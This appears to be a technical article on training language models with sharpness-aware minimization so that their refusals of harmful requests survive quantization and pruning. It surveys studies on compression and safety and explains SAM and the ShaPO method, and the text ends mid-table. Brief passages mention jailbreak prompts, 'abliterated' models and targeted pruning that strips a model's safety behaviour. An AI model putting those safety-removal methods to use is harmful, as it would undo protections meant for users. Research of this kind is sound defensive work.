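# Sharpness-aware minimization for refusal and harmlessness training in language models

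## How compression can weaken a model's refusals

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a way of training neural networks so that they keep working when their weights, the numbers that determine a network's output, change slightly. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a measure of error, at one exact setting. SAM lowers the loss at approximately the worst point within a small radius of that setting. Researchers have tried SAM and closely related methods when training language models to refuse harmful requests, hoping that the refusals will survive later changes to the weights.

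People who download a model often compress it before running it, either by rounding each weight to one of a few values or by deleting the smallest weights. Neither method protects the weights responsible for refusals, so the compressed model can be about as fluent as before but more likely to answer a harmful request.

### Training a model to refuse

A language model begins as a predictor of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers add the tendency afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning they pair harmful requests with written refusals and train the model to give those refusals a higher probability. With $w$ for the weights, $x_i$ for a harmful request and $r_i$ for its refusal, the refusal loss over $N$ examples is

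$$L_{\text{refusal}}(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_w(r_i \mid x_i)$$

An example whose refusal has probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One whose refusal has probability 0.1 adds 2.3. Putting a compliant answer $h_i$ in place of the refusal gives the harmful-answer loss, which a safe model keeps high:

$$L_{\text{harmful}}(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_w(h_i \mid x_i)$$

These two losses can change independently. A model may give low probability to both the stock refusal and the harmful answer because it gives more to another reply, such as a warning followed by a harmless suggestion.

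The overall loss applies the same logarithm to every token $t_j$ of a general text of $T$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{overall}}(w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p_w(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

Its exponential is the perplexity, the figure that papers on compression usually report.

Developers also train on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one not. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, use it to repair models after rounding: the original model's answer is the preferred one, and the rounded model's answer is the other. With $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the two answers and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, the loss is

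$$L_{\text{DPO}}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_w(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_w(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses. If training starts from the reference model, both fractions start at 1 and the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers and falls as that gap widens, so it can fall even while the refusal becomes less probable, provided the harmful answer loses probability faster. A "safety loss" is any loss that is low when the model behaves safely, and a result about one safety loss may not hold for another.

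### Rounding and deleting weights

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization takes a small group of weights, picks 16 levels for the group and rounds each weight to the nearest one. For the five weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.21, 0.08 and −0.03, a simple scheme divides the largest absolute value by 7, which gives a step of 0.10 and levels from −0.80 to 0.70. Dividing the weights by the step gives 7, −3.2, 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, which round to 7, −3, 2, 1 and 0.

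Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. At 40% sparsity, it zeroes two of every five weights.

| | | | | | | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.21 | 0.08 | −0.03 | |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.042 |
| Two smallest deleted | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.085 |

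The last column is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. Rounding changes nearly every weight, but by at most half a step, while pruning makes fewer and larger changes. A single large weight makes rounding less accurate for its neighbours. If the 0.70 were 1.40, the step would double, so −0.32 would round to −0.40 and 0.08 would round to 0.

Practical methods refine both recipes, often using sample text. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence, adjusting those not yet rounded to cancel the error so far. AWQ rescales the weights that multiply large inputs so that rounding distorts them less. NF4 spaces its 16 levels unevenly, closer together near zero, where most weights are. For pruning, the common Wanda method multiplies each weight's absolute value by the size of its inputs and deletes the weights with the lowest products. In the example, if the inputs to the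 0.08 weight were ten times as large as the others, Wanda would keep it and delete the 0.21 weight.

Developers compress models mostly to save memory. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, found that 4-bit rounding shrank Llama-3.1-8B from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes on disk and roughly halved the memory required to run it. The rounding took 10 minutes with GPTQ and under 17 with AWQ. Wanda, a pruning method, set half the weights to zero in 41 seconds, but this saved no memory because the zeros were scattered. Pruning sped the model up substantially only when the zeros followed a regular pattern, two in every four neighbouring weights, which graphics cards can exploit.

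At that price, anyone with a suitable graphics card can compress a released model, and the developer often doesn't know the person doing it. Manifund's *Evaluating the safety ethics and values of quantized and finetuned open models*, a grant proposal, points to the popularity of quantized copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Von Rad and colleagues note that whoever deploys a compressed model often can't retrain it for safety. A developer who wants refusals to hold in those copies has to prepare the model for compression before release.

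### Counting refusals

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answered harmfully according to a judge, usually a program. The method that takes the least compute is prefix matching, which checks the start of the answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as compliance. Other judges are trained classifiers or language models that rate the content of the whole answer.

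The two kinds of measure can give very different results. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a model with extra safety training. Prefix matching found no refusals, while the StrongREJECT grader, a classifier, marked 34.5% of the answers as harmful. By these measures, about two thirds of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Training had penalized needless refusals, and the model had learned to say that a request was illegal and then offer a safe alternative. Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that the grader also overestimated harm, since it gives low harm scores only to plain refusals.

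Compression produces a lot of broken output, and whether a model that produces it looks dangerous or safe depends on the scoring rule. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, including irrelevant and inadequate ones. A classifier looking for harmful content would instead pass most gibberish as safe.

Classifiers also make clear mistakes. Von Rad and colleagues checked theirs against human labels and found 91% agreement overall but only 61.5% on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing. In one case the model refused in "leetspeak", with digits in place of letters, and the classifier labeled the refusal harmful.

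Refusal rates also vary by chance, because models usually pick each token partly at random, to a degree set by the "temperature". *The Instability of Safety* (2025) used a "flip rate" to measure how often a model's decision on a harmful prompt changed between runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but if each of a few hundred prompts is tried only once, a shift of two or three points in the refusal rate is weak evidence of a real change.

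### Refusal after quantization

Chen and colleagues report some of the largest increases in ASR. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 0.3% before compression. After AWQ it was 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2, while the 4-bit model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, fell only from 6.65 to 6.51. In another test with different sampling settings, the ASR was 25.1% for the uncompressed model and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ. In both tests, rounding to 4 bits raised the ASR by about 17 points.

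More than half of the rise from 0.3% to 17.4% had already happened at 8 bits, where the rounding step is about 18 times finer. If damage simply grew with the rounding error, 8-bit rounding should have done very little, so something else in the model or the set-up probably contributed.

Broader surveys have found less damage from compression. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families and had a panel of six models judge about 322,000 responses. Four-bit AWQ left ASR unchanged or lower in seven of the nine. The clear increase was in SmolLM3-3B, which was already the least safe model before quantization. Prosvirnin and colleagues rounded six models to 4 bits with NF4, and the harm rate did not rise in any of them.

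| Model | Method | ASR at 16 bits | ASR at 4 bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AWQ | 0.3% | 17.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| SmolLM3-3B | AWQ | 18.5% | 36.0% | Prasad and Pal |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NF4 | 20.4% | 18.8% | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | NF4 | 4.8% | 4.8% | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | NF4 | 6.7% | 5.4% | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B | NF4 | 2.2% | 2.2% | Prosvirnin and colleagues |

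The prompts and judges differ between the three studies, so the rows are comparable across but not down.

Compression may weaken a model's refusals without changing its ASR. Prosvirnin and colleagues used the models' internal activity at the end of the prompt, before any answer, to measure how well words related to danger and compliance separated harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming. On their combined measure, the margin between the two kinds of prompt shrank somewhat at 4 bits for all three ordinary Qwen3 models, although their answers became no more harmful. The measure is correlational and depends on a fixed word list, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

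The choice of rounding method also matters, but the best method differs between models. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) assessed 66 quantized variants of four models in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 93.06% of their questions at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it gave safe answers to 93.25% with the QUIK method, 89.50% with AWQ and 84.44% with QUIP#. On Mistral-7B, AWQ did best and QUIK worst. The study also showed that easy tests can miss a loss of refusals. A multiple-choice safety benchmark did not distinguish the ordinary Llama model from an "abliterated" copy, whose refusals had been deliberately removed.

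General ability is a poor guide to how much safety a model retains after compression. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, GPTQ and AWQ both kept about 99% or more of a model's score on knowledge questions at 4 bits. GPTQ kept 84% of the original safety score for Llama-3.1-8B and 87% for Qwen-2.5-7B, while AWQ kept 98% and 93%. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, which is essentially zero. The safety score measures more than refusal of misuse, since it also includes resistance to jailbreaks and avoidance of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones). Even so, the results suggest that a method that protects the overall loss may not protect the safety loss.

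### Refusal after pruning

In 2024, Wei and colleagues used pruning to probe which parts of a model matter for safety. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes how experimenters in this line of research scored parts of the network separately on benign and harmful prompts, then removed those that mattered most for safety, which turned an aligned model into a jailbroken one. Unlike this targeted attack, ordinary pruning does not single out those parts, but it does not protect them either.

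Hasan and colleagues found that untargeted pruning could strengthen refusals. They used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models, then posed each of 225 harmful tasks inside ten jailbreak prompts. Llama-2 Chat refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, by 8.5% on average across five categories of harm, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Mistral Instruct, the least safe of the three before pruning, did not refuse more often. Llama-2 Chat's perplexity rose from 6.94 without pruning to 7.16 at 20% sparsity and 7.26 at 30%, so its overall loss got worse even while its refusals increased. Because the researchers counted poor answers as successful attacks, the improvement cannot be an effect of the model breaking down.

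Other apparent safety gains may not be real. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text, and sorted their outputs into genuine refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent failures. Removing half the weights with Wanda reduced harmful compliance, but mainly because the model so often produced nonsense. Under NF4 rounding, only 1.9% of outputs were incoherent failures, and 33.9% were genuine refusals.

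The model seems to matter as much as the amount of pruning. After removing half the weights, von Rad and colleagues measured a retained safety score of about 101% for Llama-3.1-8B and 77% to 78% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen's score was higher, at 89% to 92%, under the more restrictive two-in-four pattern, even though that pattern did more damage to its general abilities. All these experiments used Wanda or other data-driven scores to select weights, so they provide little direct evidence about plain magnitude pruning, the simplest method.

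### The flatness hypothesis

Compression sometimes weakens refusal badly, often leaves it unchanged and occasionally strengthens it, and neither the number of bits nor the model's general ability predicts which will happen. One possible explanation is the shape of the safety loss around the released weights $w$, which compression changes to $w+\delta$. If the loss rises steeply around $w$, even a small $\delta$ could undo the safety training. If the loss stays low at every point within a radius $\rho$ of $w$, a region known as a flat basin, it remains low after any compression that moves the weights by less than $\rho$.

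By definition, small weight changes within a flat basin barely change the loss. The hypothesis to test is that training can produce such a basin for the safety loss, wide enough to contain the weight changes from 4-bit rounding or magnitude pruning, and that a model that stays inside it will keep refusing harmful requests.

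## How sharpness-aware minimization works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced SAM for image classifiers in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. They wanted to reduce errors on new images, and earlier work had linked flat minima to low error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SAM cut one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. The method works with any differentiable loss, so a developer can apply it to the refusal loss.

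With $L$ for the loss and $w$ for the weights, SAM's objective is

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} \; L(w+\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a change to all the weights at once, $\|\varepsilon\|$ is its straight-line length and $\rho$ is the radius.

### One training step

Finding the exact maximum would mean searching a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Foret and colleagues replace the loss with its straight-line approximation around $w$:

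$$L(w+\varepsilon) \approx L(w) + \varepsilon\cdot\nabla L(w)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists the slope of the loss along each weight. Only the last term depends on $\varepsilon$, and it is largest when $\varepsilon$ points the same way as the gradient and uses the whole radius:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}$$

A training step on a batch of examples then goes as follows:

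1. Compute the gradient at the current weights $w$.
2. Rescale it to length $\rho$ and add it, which moves the weights uphill to $w+\hat\varepsilon$.
3. Compute a second gradient there.
4. Subtract $\hat\varepsilon$ to restore $w$.
5. Update the restored weights with the second gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation per step. The developer also has to choose $\rho$. Foret and colleagues found that 0.05 was a good default for their image networks.

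### An example with two weights

Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and a loss with two valleys:

$$L(a,b)=\min\{\,50a^2+2b^2,\;\; 0.3+5(a-1)^2+5b^2\,\}$$

The sharp valley has its bottom at (0, 0), where the loss is 0, and the loss rises steeply along $a$. The flat valley has its bottom at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.3, and the loss rises gently in every direction. The sharp valley is better by the ordinary loss.

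With a radius of 0.1, SAM's objective reverses the order. A move of 0.1 along $a$ raises the loss in the sharp valley from 0 to 0.50, while no move of that length in the flat valley takes the loss above 0.35. The flat valley has the lower worst-case loss because its higher floor adds less to the loss than the sharp valley's steep walls do. At a radius below about 0.08, the sharp valley has the lower worst-case loss.

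Suppose training has reached the point (0.03, 1), on the side of the sharp valley. The gradient there is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat\varepsilon$ is (0.06, 0.08). At the uphill point (0.09, 1.08), the gradient is (9, 4.32). With a learning rate of 0.004, SAM moves the weights to (−0.006, 0.983), while ordinary gradient descent would move them to (0.018, 0.984). The two methods move nearly the same distance along $b$, but SAM moves three times as far as gradient descent along $a$ and overshoots the valley floor.

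Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proved that in a single bowl-shaped (quadratic) valley, SAM almost always keeps overshooting the floor, bouncing from side to side along the steepest direction. If $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction, the bounces land at a distance of $\eta\rho\lambda/(2-\eta\lambda)$ from the floor. In the sharp valley $\lambda$ is 100, so the distance is 0.025, which is too short to carry the weights over the ridge into the flat valley. Training can therefore stay in the sharp valley even though the flat one scores better on SAM's objective.

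### What the objective penalizes

Putting $\hat\varepsilon$ into the straight-line approximation gives

$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\varepsilon) \approx L(w)+\rho\,\|\nabla L(w)\|$$

so to first order SAM penalizes steep slopes. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero and the next term takes over, $\tfrac12\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This term is largest when $\varepsilon$ points in the direction of greatest curvature, whose curvature is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$:

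$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\varepsilon) \approx L(w)+\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$$

For the sharp valley, the penalty is ½ × 0.01 × 100, or 0.50, as before.

SAM never computes the Hessian, which for a language model would have far too many entries to store. It gets the information it needs from the difference between two nearby gradients:

$$\nabla L(w+\hat\varepsilon)\approx\nabla L(w)+H\hat\varepsilon$$

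In the worked step, the gradient changed by (6, 0.32), which is the move (0.06, 0.08) multiplied by the curvatures 100 and 4. The extra term $H\hat\varepsilon$ is also the gradient of the penalty $\rho\|\nabla L(w)\|$, so a step against the second gradient lowers the loss and the penalty together.

The same term can pull weights along a valley towards its wider parts. Consider the loss $\tfrac12(100-90b)a^2$ for $b$ between 0 and 1. The loss is zero along the valley floor, $a=0$, but the curvature across the valley falls from 100 at $b=0$ to 10 at $b=1$. For weights bouncing at $a=0.025$ near the sharp end, the slope along $b$ is −0.028. SAM instead uses the slope at the uphill point, near $a=0.125$, which is −0.70, about 25 times as steep. Bartlett and colleagues showed that this drift amounts to gradient descent on $\lambda_{\max}$. In an image network, Foret and colleagues measured a $\lambda_{\max}$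 of about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM.

### Where a single uphill step falls short

At (0.03, 1), the straight-line approximation predicts a loss increase of 0.50. The actual increase at SAM's uphill point is 0.69, and the largest increase anywhere within the radius is 0.86. The error can be much worse near the valley floor. At (0, 0.05), the gradient points entirely along $b$, the gentle direction, so SAM's uphill step raises the loss by only 0.04, while a step of the same length along $a$ would raise it by 0.50. At the exact bottom, the gradient is zero, so the formula gives no direction.

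Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, showed that with this shortcut, exactly minimizing the loss at the uphill point would reduce the smallest non-zero curvature instead of the largest. The weights could settle where the gradient points in the direction of least non-zero curvature. SAM avoids this through a second shortcut, in which it ignores how the uphill move $\hat\varepsilon$ depends on $w$ when it computes the second gradient. The gradient then gradually lines up with the direction of largest curvature, and $\lambda_{\max}$ falls. The proof assumes a small radius, a small learning rate, minima that form a connected surface and gradients computed on all the training data at once.

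Foret and colleagues also tried taking several uphill steps. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the estimated sharpness was 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five, but the test error was 2.77% in both cases. The sharpness that a single step misses could matter more for compression, where the aim is to keep the loss low at a particular distance from the trained weights.

### Layers of different sizes

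SAM uses one radius for the whole network, which causes problems when layers differ in scale. If one layer's weights have a norm (overall length) of 10 and another's have a norm of 0.1, a move of 0.05 changes the large layer by 0.5% and the small one by 50%.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, gave each layer $l$ a radius proportional to the norm of its weights:

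$$\|\varepsilon_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.005, both layers in the example could move by 0.5%. The rest of the procedure is close to SAM: move uphill, take a gradient, restore the weights and update. Wu and colleagues designed it for image classifiers that train on deliberately misleading images, so it perturbs the images and the weights together. On CIFAR-10, it raised one network's best accuracy on such images from 52.8% to 55.4%. A larger $\gamma$ of 0.02 produced the flattest loss but lower accuracy. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting. It also reports that large perturbations do harm, presumably because the network uses capacity to resist them.

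Relative radii also address the problem that sharpness can change when the model's behaviour does not. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same. For example, in a tiny network that outputs $w_1w_2$, with the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the weights (1, 1) and (3, ⅓) give the same output and zero loss, but $\lambda_{\max}$ is 2 at the first point and 9.1 at the second.

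Adaptive SAM, from Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, removes this dependence by measuring each weight's change relative to its own size:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i}{w_i}\right)^2}\le\rho, \qquad \hat\varepsilon_i=\rho\,\frac{w_i^2\,g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2g_j^2}}$$

where $g_i$ is the slope along weight $i$. Large weights may now move further than small ones, and the two points in the example come out equally sharp. A radius based on the norm of a whole layer would not achieve this in general, since it does not cancel a rescaling of individual neurons within the layer. Across image networks trained with different settings, Kwon and colleagues found that the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test loss rose from 0.17 to 0.64 when they used the adaptive measure. The gain in accuracy was smaller: on ImageNet, a large image collection, adaptive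 SAM reached 76.6% and SAM 76.4%.

Relative measures suit 4-bit rounding in one respect, since the rounding step also grows in proportion to the weights in a group.

### Worst case and average case

SAM guards against the worst direction. The average-case alternative is to minimize the mean loss over random directions $v$ of length 1:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_v\left[L(w+\rho v)\right]$$

Near a minimum of a model with $n$ weights, the mean rise is about $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the average of the Hessian's $n$ eigenvalues. A single steep direction counts for only one part in $n$. In the two-valley example, that is enough to reverse the ranking again:

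| | Loss at the bottom | Highest loss within 0.1 | Mean loss at distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp valley | 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Flat valley | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In real networks the two measures can differ greatly. Wu and colleagues found that random perturbations had to be about as large as the weights ($\gamma$ near 1) to flatten the loss as much as worst-case perturbations did at $\gamma = 0.005$. Foret and colleagues also got better accuracy from uphill perturbations than from random ones. For compression, however, the worst case may be too pessimistic, because ordinary rounding is not designed to move the weights in the steepest direction. Rounding errors are not uniformly random either, since they depend on the weights and the rounding method.

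Which of the two objectives SAM minimizes also depends on how many examples go into each uphill step. Wen and colleagues proved that SAM lowers $\lambda_{\max}$ when it uses the full training set, but lowers the sum of the eigenvalues, the average-case quantity, when it uses one example at a time. Their theory does not establish what happens between these extremes, where practical training falls. Foret and colleagues got lower test error with smaller groups of examples, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) describes both small groups and worst-case perturbations as essential to SAM's benefit.

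### SAM in language models

SAM has had some success with pretrained language models. In *SQuAT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, while simulating rounding to 2, 3 or 4 bits. Adding SAM improved results on a set of language tasks by about 1% and lowered the measured sharpness. This is evidence about task accuracy in a model trained with rounding, an easier test than rounding a finished model.

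*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applied SAM to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This kind of training tends to concentrate a model's answers on a few solutions that were already likely. With SAM, the models solved more problems when allowed 256 attempts, and their accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same.

Training from scratch has gone less well. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained models of up to 1.2 billion weights on web text. Ordinary SAM did worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer, even though it used twice the computation per step. It had nevertheless done what its name promises, as the results for a model with 24 million weights show:

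| Training method | Loss on new text | $\lambda_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 |
| Preconditioned functional SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 |

SAM produced the lowest curvature and the worst loss. To explain this, Singh and colleagues split the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla L(w)=J(w)\,r(w)$$

The factor $J$ describes how the weights affect the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The factor $r$ is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Training can reduce sharpness through either factor. Changing $J$ makes the network's function smoother, while changing $r$ may only make the model more confident. The curvature of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about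 0.01 at 0.99, whether or not the token is correct. In image models, the two factors contributed comparably for most of training, but in language models $r$ dominated.

Functional SAM closes that route. It computes $J$ at the uphill point but keeps $r$ from the original weights, so the update becomes

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,J(w+\hat\varepsilon)\,r(w)$$

"Preconditioning" rescales the uphill move with the statistics AdamW already keeps about each weight's gradients. The combination beat AdamW at every size, though only narrowly at 1.2 billion weights (2.61 against 2.63). Singh and colleagues did not test refusals, but they also ran a simple magnitude-pruning test without retraining. The loss on general text rose more slowly in models trained with the sharpness-aware methods than in those trained with AdamW.

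The refusal loss is also computed from token probabilities, so SAM could flatten it by making the model more confident in its refusals. This might still help, since a larger lead over the harmful answer is harder for rounding to erase. But a loss that is flat near the trained weights can still be high farther away. Suppose a model chooses between a refusal and a harmful answer, and the refusal's logit is 5 higher. The refusal loss is then 0.007, and its curvature with respect to that lead is about the same. If compression reduces the lead by 2, the loss rises only to 0.05, but if it reduces the lead by 8, the harmful answer comes out ahead and the loss rises to 3.05.

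## Flattening the preference loss on safety data

ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimization) applies SAM to preference training on safety data. Yang, Tao and colleagues designed it in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) to keep models safe on unfamiliar kinds of prompt and after training on wrongly labeled examples. They did not quantize or prune their models, so their results are only indirect evidence about compression, but they help show whether flattening a safety loss makes a model safer.

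Unlike ordinary SAM, ShaPO perturbs only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. Yang and colleagues were concerned that flattening the loss in every direction would also constrain weights unrelated to safety, and that the model would then perform worse on new prompts.

### Choosing the weights to perturb

The selection method comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who studied toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small early model. As a language model processes a token, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Part of what a layer adds is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

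$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $a$ is a simple non-linear function. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly the value vector $v_i$ contributes, and the value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. GPT2-medium has 24 layers with 4,096 value vectors each, and some of these vectors promote insults. When Lee and colleagues subtracted one such vector from the last layer's residual stream, a toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.31.

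ShaPO looks for the value vectors most closely related to safety in three steps:

1. Run the model on answers labeled safe or unsafe, and record the final layer's residual stream $h$ for each.
2. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that consists of one direction $p$, to tell the two groups apart. With $y=+1$ for safe and $y=-1$ for unsafe, the probe minimizes $\mathbb{E}\log(1+e^{-y\langle p,h\rangle})$.
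3. Score every value vector by $s_j=|\langle v_j,p\rangle|$ and select the top 1%.

Because of the absolute value, the selection includes vectors that push towards unsafe answers and vectors that push away from them. The formula also favours long vectors. If $p$ is (0.6, 0.8), the vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) score 5 and 0.5, although they point the same way. The paper's appendix instead describes cosine similarity, which ignores length and would give both a score of 1, so the two descriptions can select different weights.

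LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 value vectors each. The top 1% is about 4,600 vectors, which contain roughly 19 million of the model's 8 billion weights.

To justify such a small selection, Yang and colleagues ranked neurons (each has one value vector) by their scores, perturbed them to raise the safety loss as much as possible, and added up the increases. Fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the total increase, and the top 1% for over 90%. Randomly chosen groups of the same size accounted for much less.

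This concentration applies to perturbations chosen to do the most damage. Rounding spreads error over nearly all the weights, so these neurons might account for a much smaller share of the damage from rounding.

It is also unclear how well the probe isolates safety in the larger models. Yang and colleagues translated each probe direction into the tokens it most resembles. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, these were mostly profanities and words such as "immoral" and "hypocrisy", but for LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they were mostly scraps of code and unrelated word fragments, with a few obscenities.

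### The restricted training step

With $S$ for the selected weights and $g_S$ for the gradient of the loss along them, the uphill move and the update are

$$\hat\varepsilon_S=\rho\,\frac{g_S}{\|g_S\|}, \qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\varepsilon_S)$$

Only the selected weights move uphill, but the second gradient updates all the weights. To save computation, Yang and colleagues made this kind of update on every fifth training step and ordinary updates in between. Training the larger models still took nearly twice as long as with DPO. They don't state the radius $\rho$ they used, so readers can't compare the size of the flattened region with how far rounding moves the weights.

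The token-level version, ShaPO-T, takes $L$ to be the DPO loss or one of its variants. The reward-level version, ShaPO-R, gets its training target from a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. If $R$ is the reward model's score and $s$ is the score from the model in training, such as the log-probability of the answer, then

$$t=\sigma\big(\beta_r[R(y^+)-R(y^-)]\big), \qquad q=\sigma\big(s(y^+)-s(y^-)\big)$$

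$$L_{\text{reward}}=-t\log q-(1-t)\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest when the model's preference $q$ matches the reward model's preference $t$, the target. Yang and colleagues set $\beta_r$ to 10, so a score gap of 0.1 gives a target of 0.73 and a gap of 1 gives a target above 0.9999. Many gaps in their data were far larger than 1, so the target was usually close to 0 or 1.

Swapping the preferred and rejected answers turns $t$ into $1-t$ and $q$ into $1-q$, which leaves this loss unchanged, so labeling errors of this kind don't affect it. Yang and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers in up to 40% of the training pairs for Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. ShaPO-R did best at every error rate, which they attribute to the reward model. ShaPO-T, which depends on the labels, also consistently did better than the methods without flattening.

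### Headline results

Yang and colleagues trained four base models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of answer pairs with safety labels. They tested the models on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on four other benchmarks: Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, SaladBench and the safety part of HH-RLHF. They scored the answers with two classifiers, MD-Judge and an NVIDIA safety model, whose results often differed widely. On HarmBench, the attack success rate of the original LLaMA-3-8B was 87.5% by one classifier and 23.5% by the other.

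On the held-out prompts, LLaMA-3-8B had an ASR of 26.57% after DPO and 2.76% after ShaPO-T, according to MD-Judge. Most of that difference does not come from flattening, because the ASR was 27.32% when Yang and colleagues added ShaPO's selective flattening to the DPO loss. The version that reached 2.76% must therefore use a different base loss, almost certainly Dr.DPO, which reached 4.39% without flattening. For ShaPO-R, the paper's ablation shows directly that the version with the headline ASR of 1.13% is built on Dr.DPO.

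Dr.DPO comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, and its purpose is to limit the influence of wrongly labeled pairs. If $h$ is the log-probability that the model assigns to a pair's labeled preference, so that the DPO loss is the average of $-h$, then

$$L_{\text{Dr.DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{h/\beta'}\right]$$

The gradient weights each pair in proportion to $e^{h/\beta'}$. At $\beta'=1$, the value used in the ShaPO experiments, this weight is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the labeled preference, so a pair with probability 0.9 gets nine times the weight of a pair with probability 0.1. As $\beta'$ grows, the weights become more equal and the loss approaches ordinary DPO.

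Dr.DPO also accounts for most of the improvement on the four other benchmarks, except with Pythia-2.8B. The table gives the average ASR across those benchmarks and both judges.

| Base model | DPO | Dr.DPO | ShaPO-T | ShaPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.21% | 23.90% | 7.71% | 6.91% |
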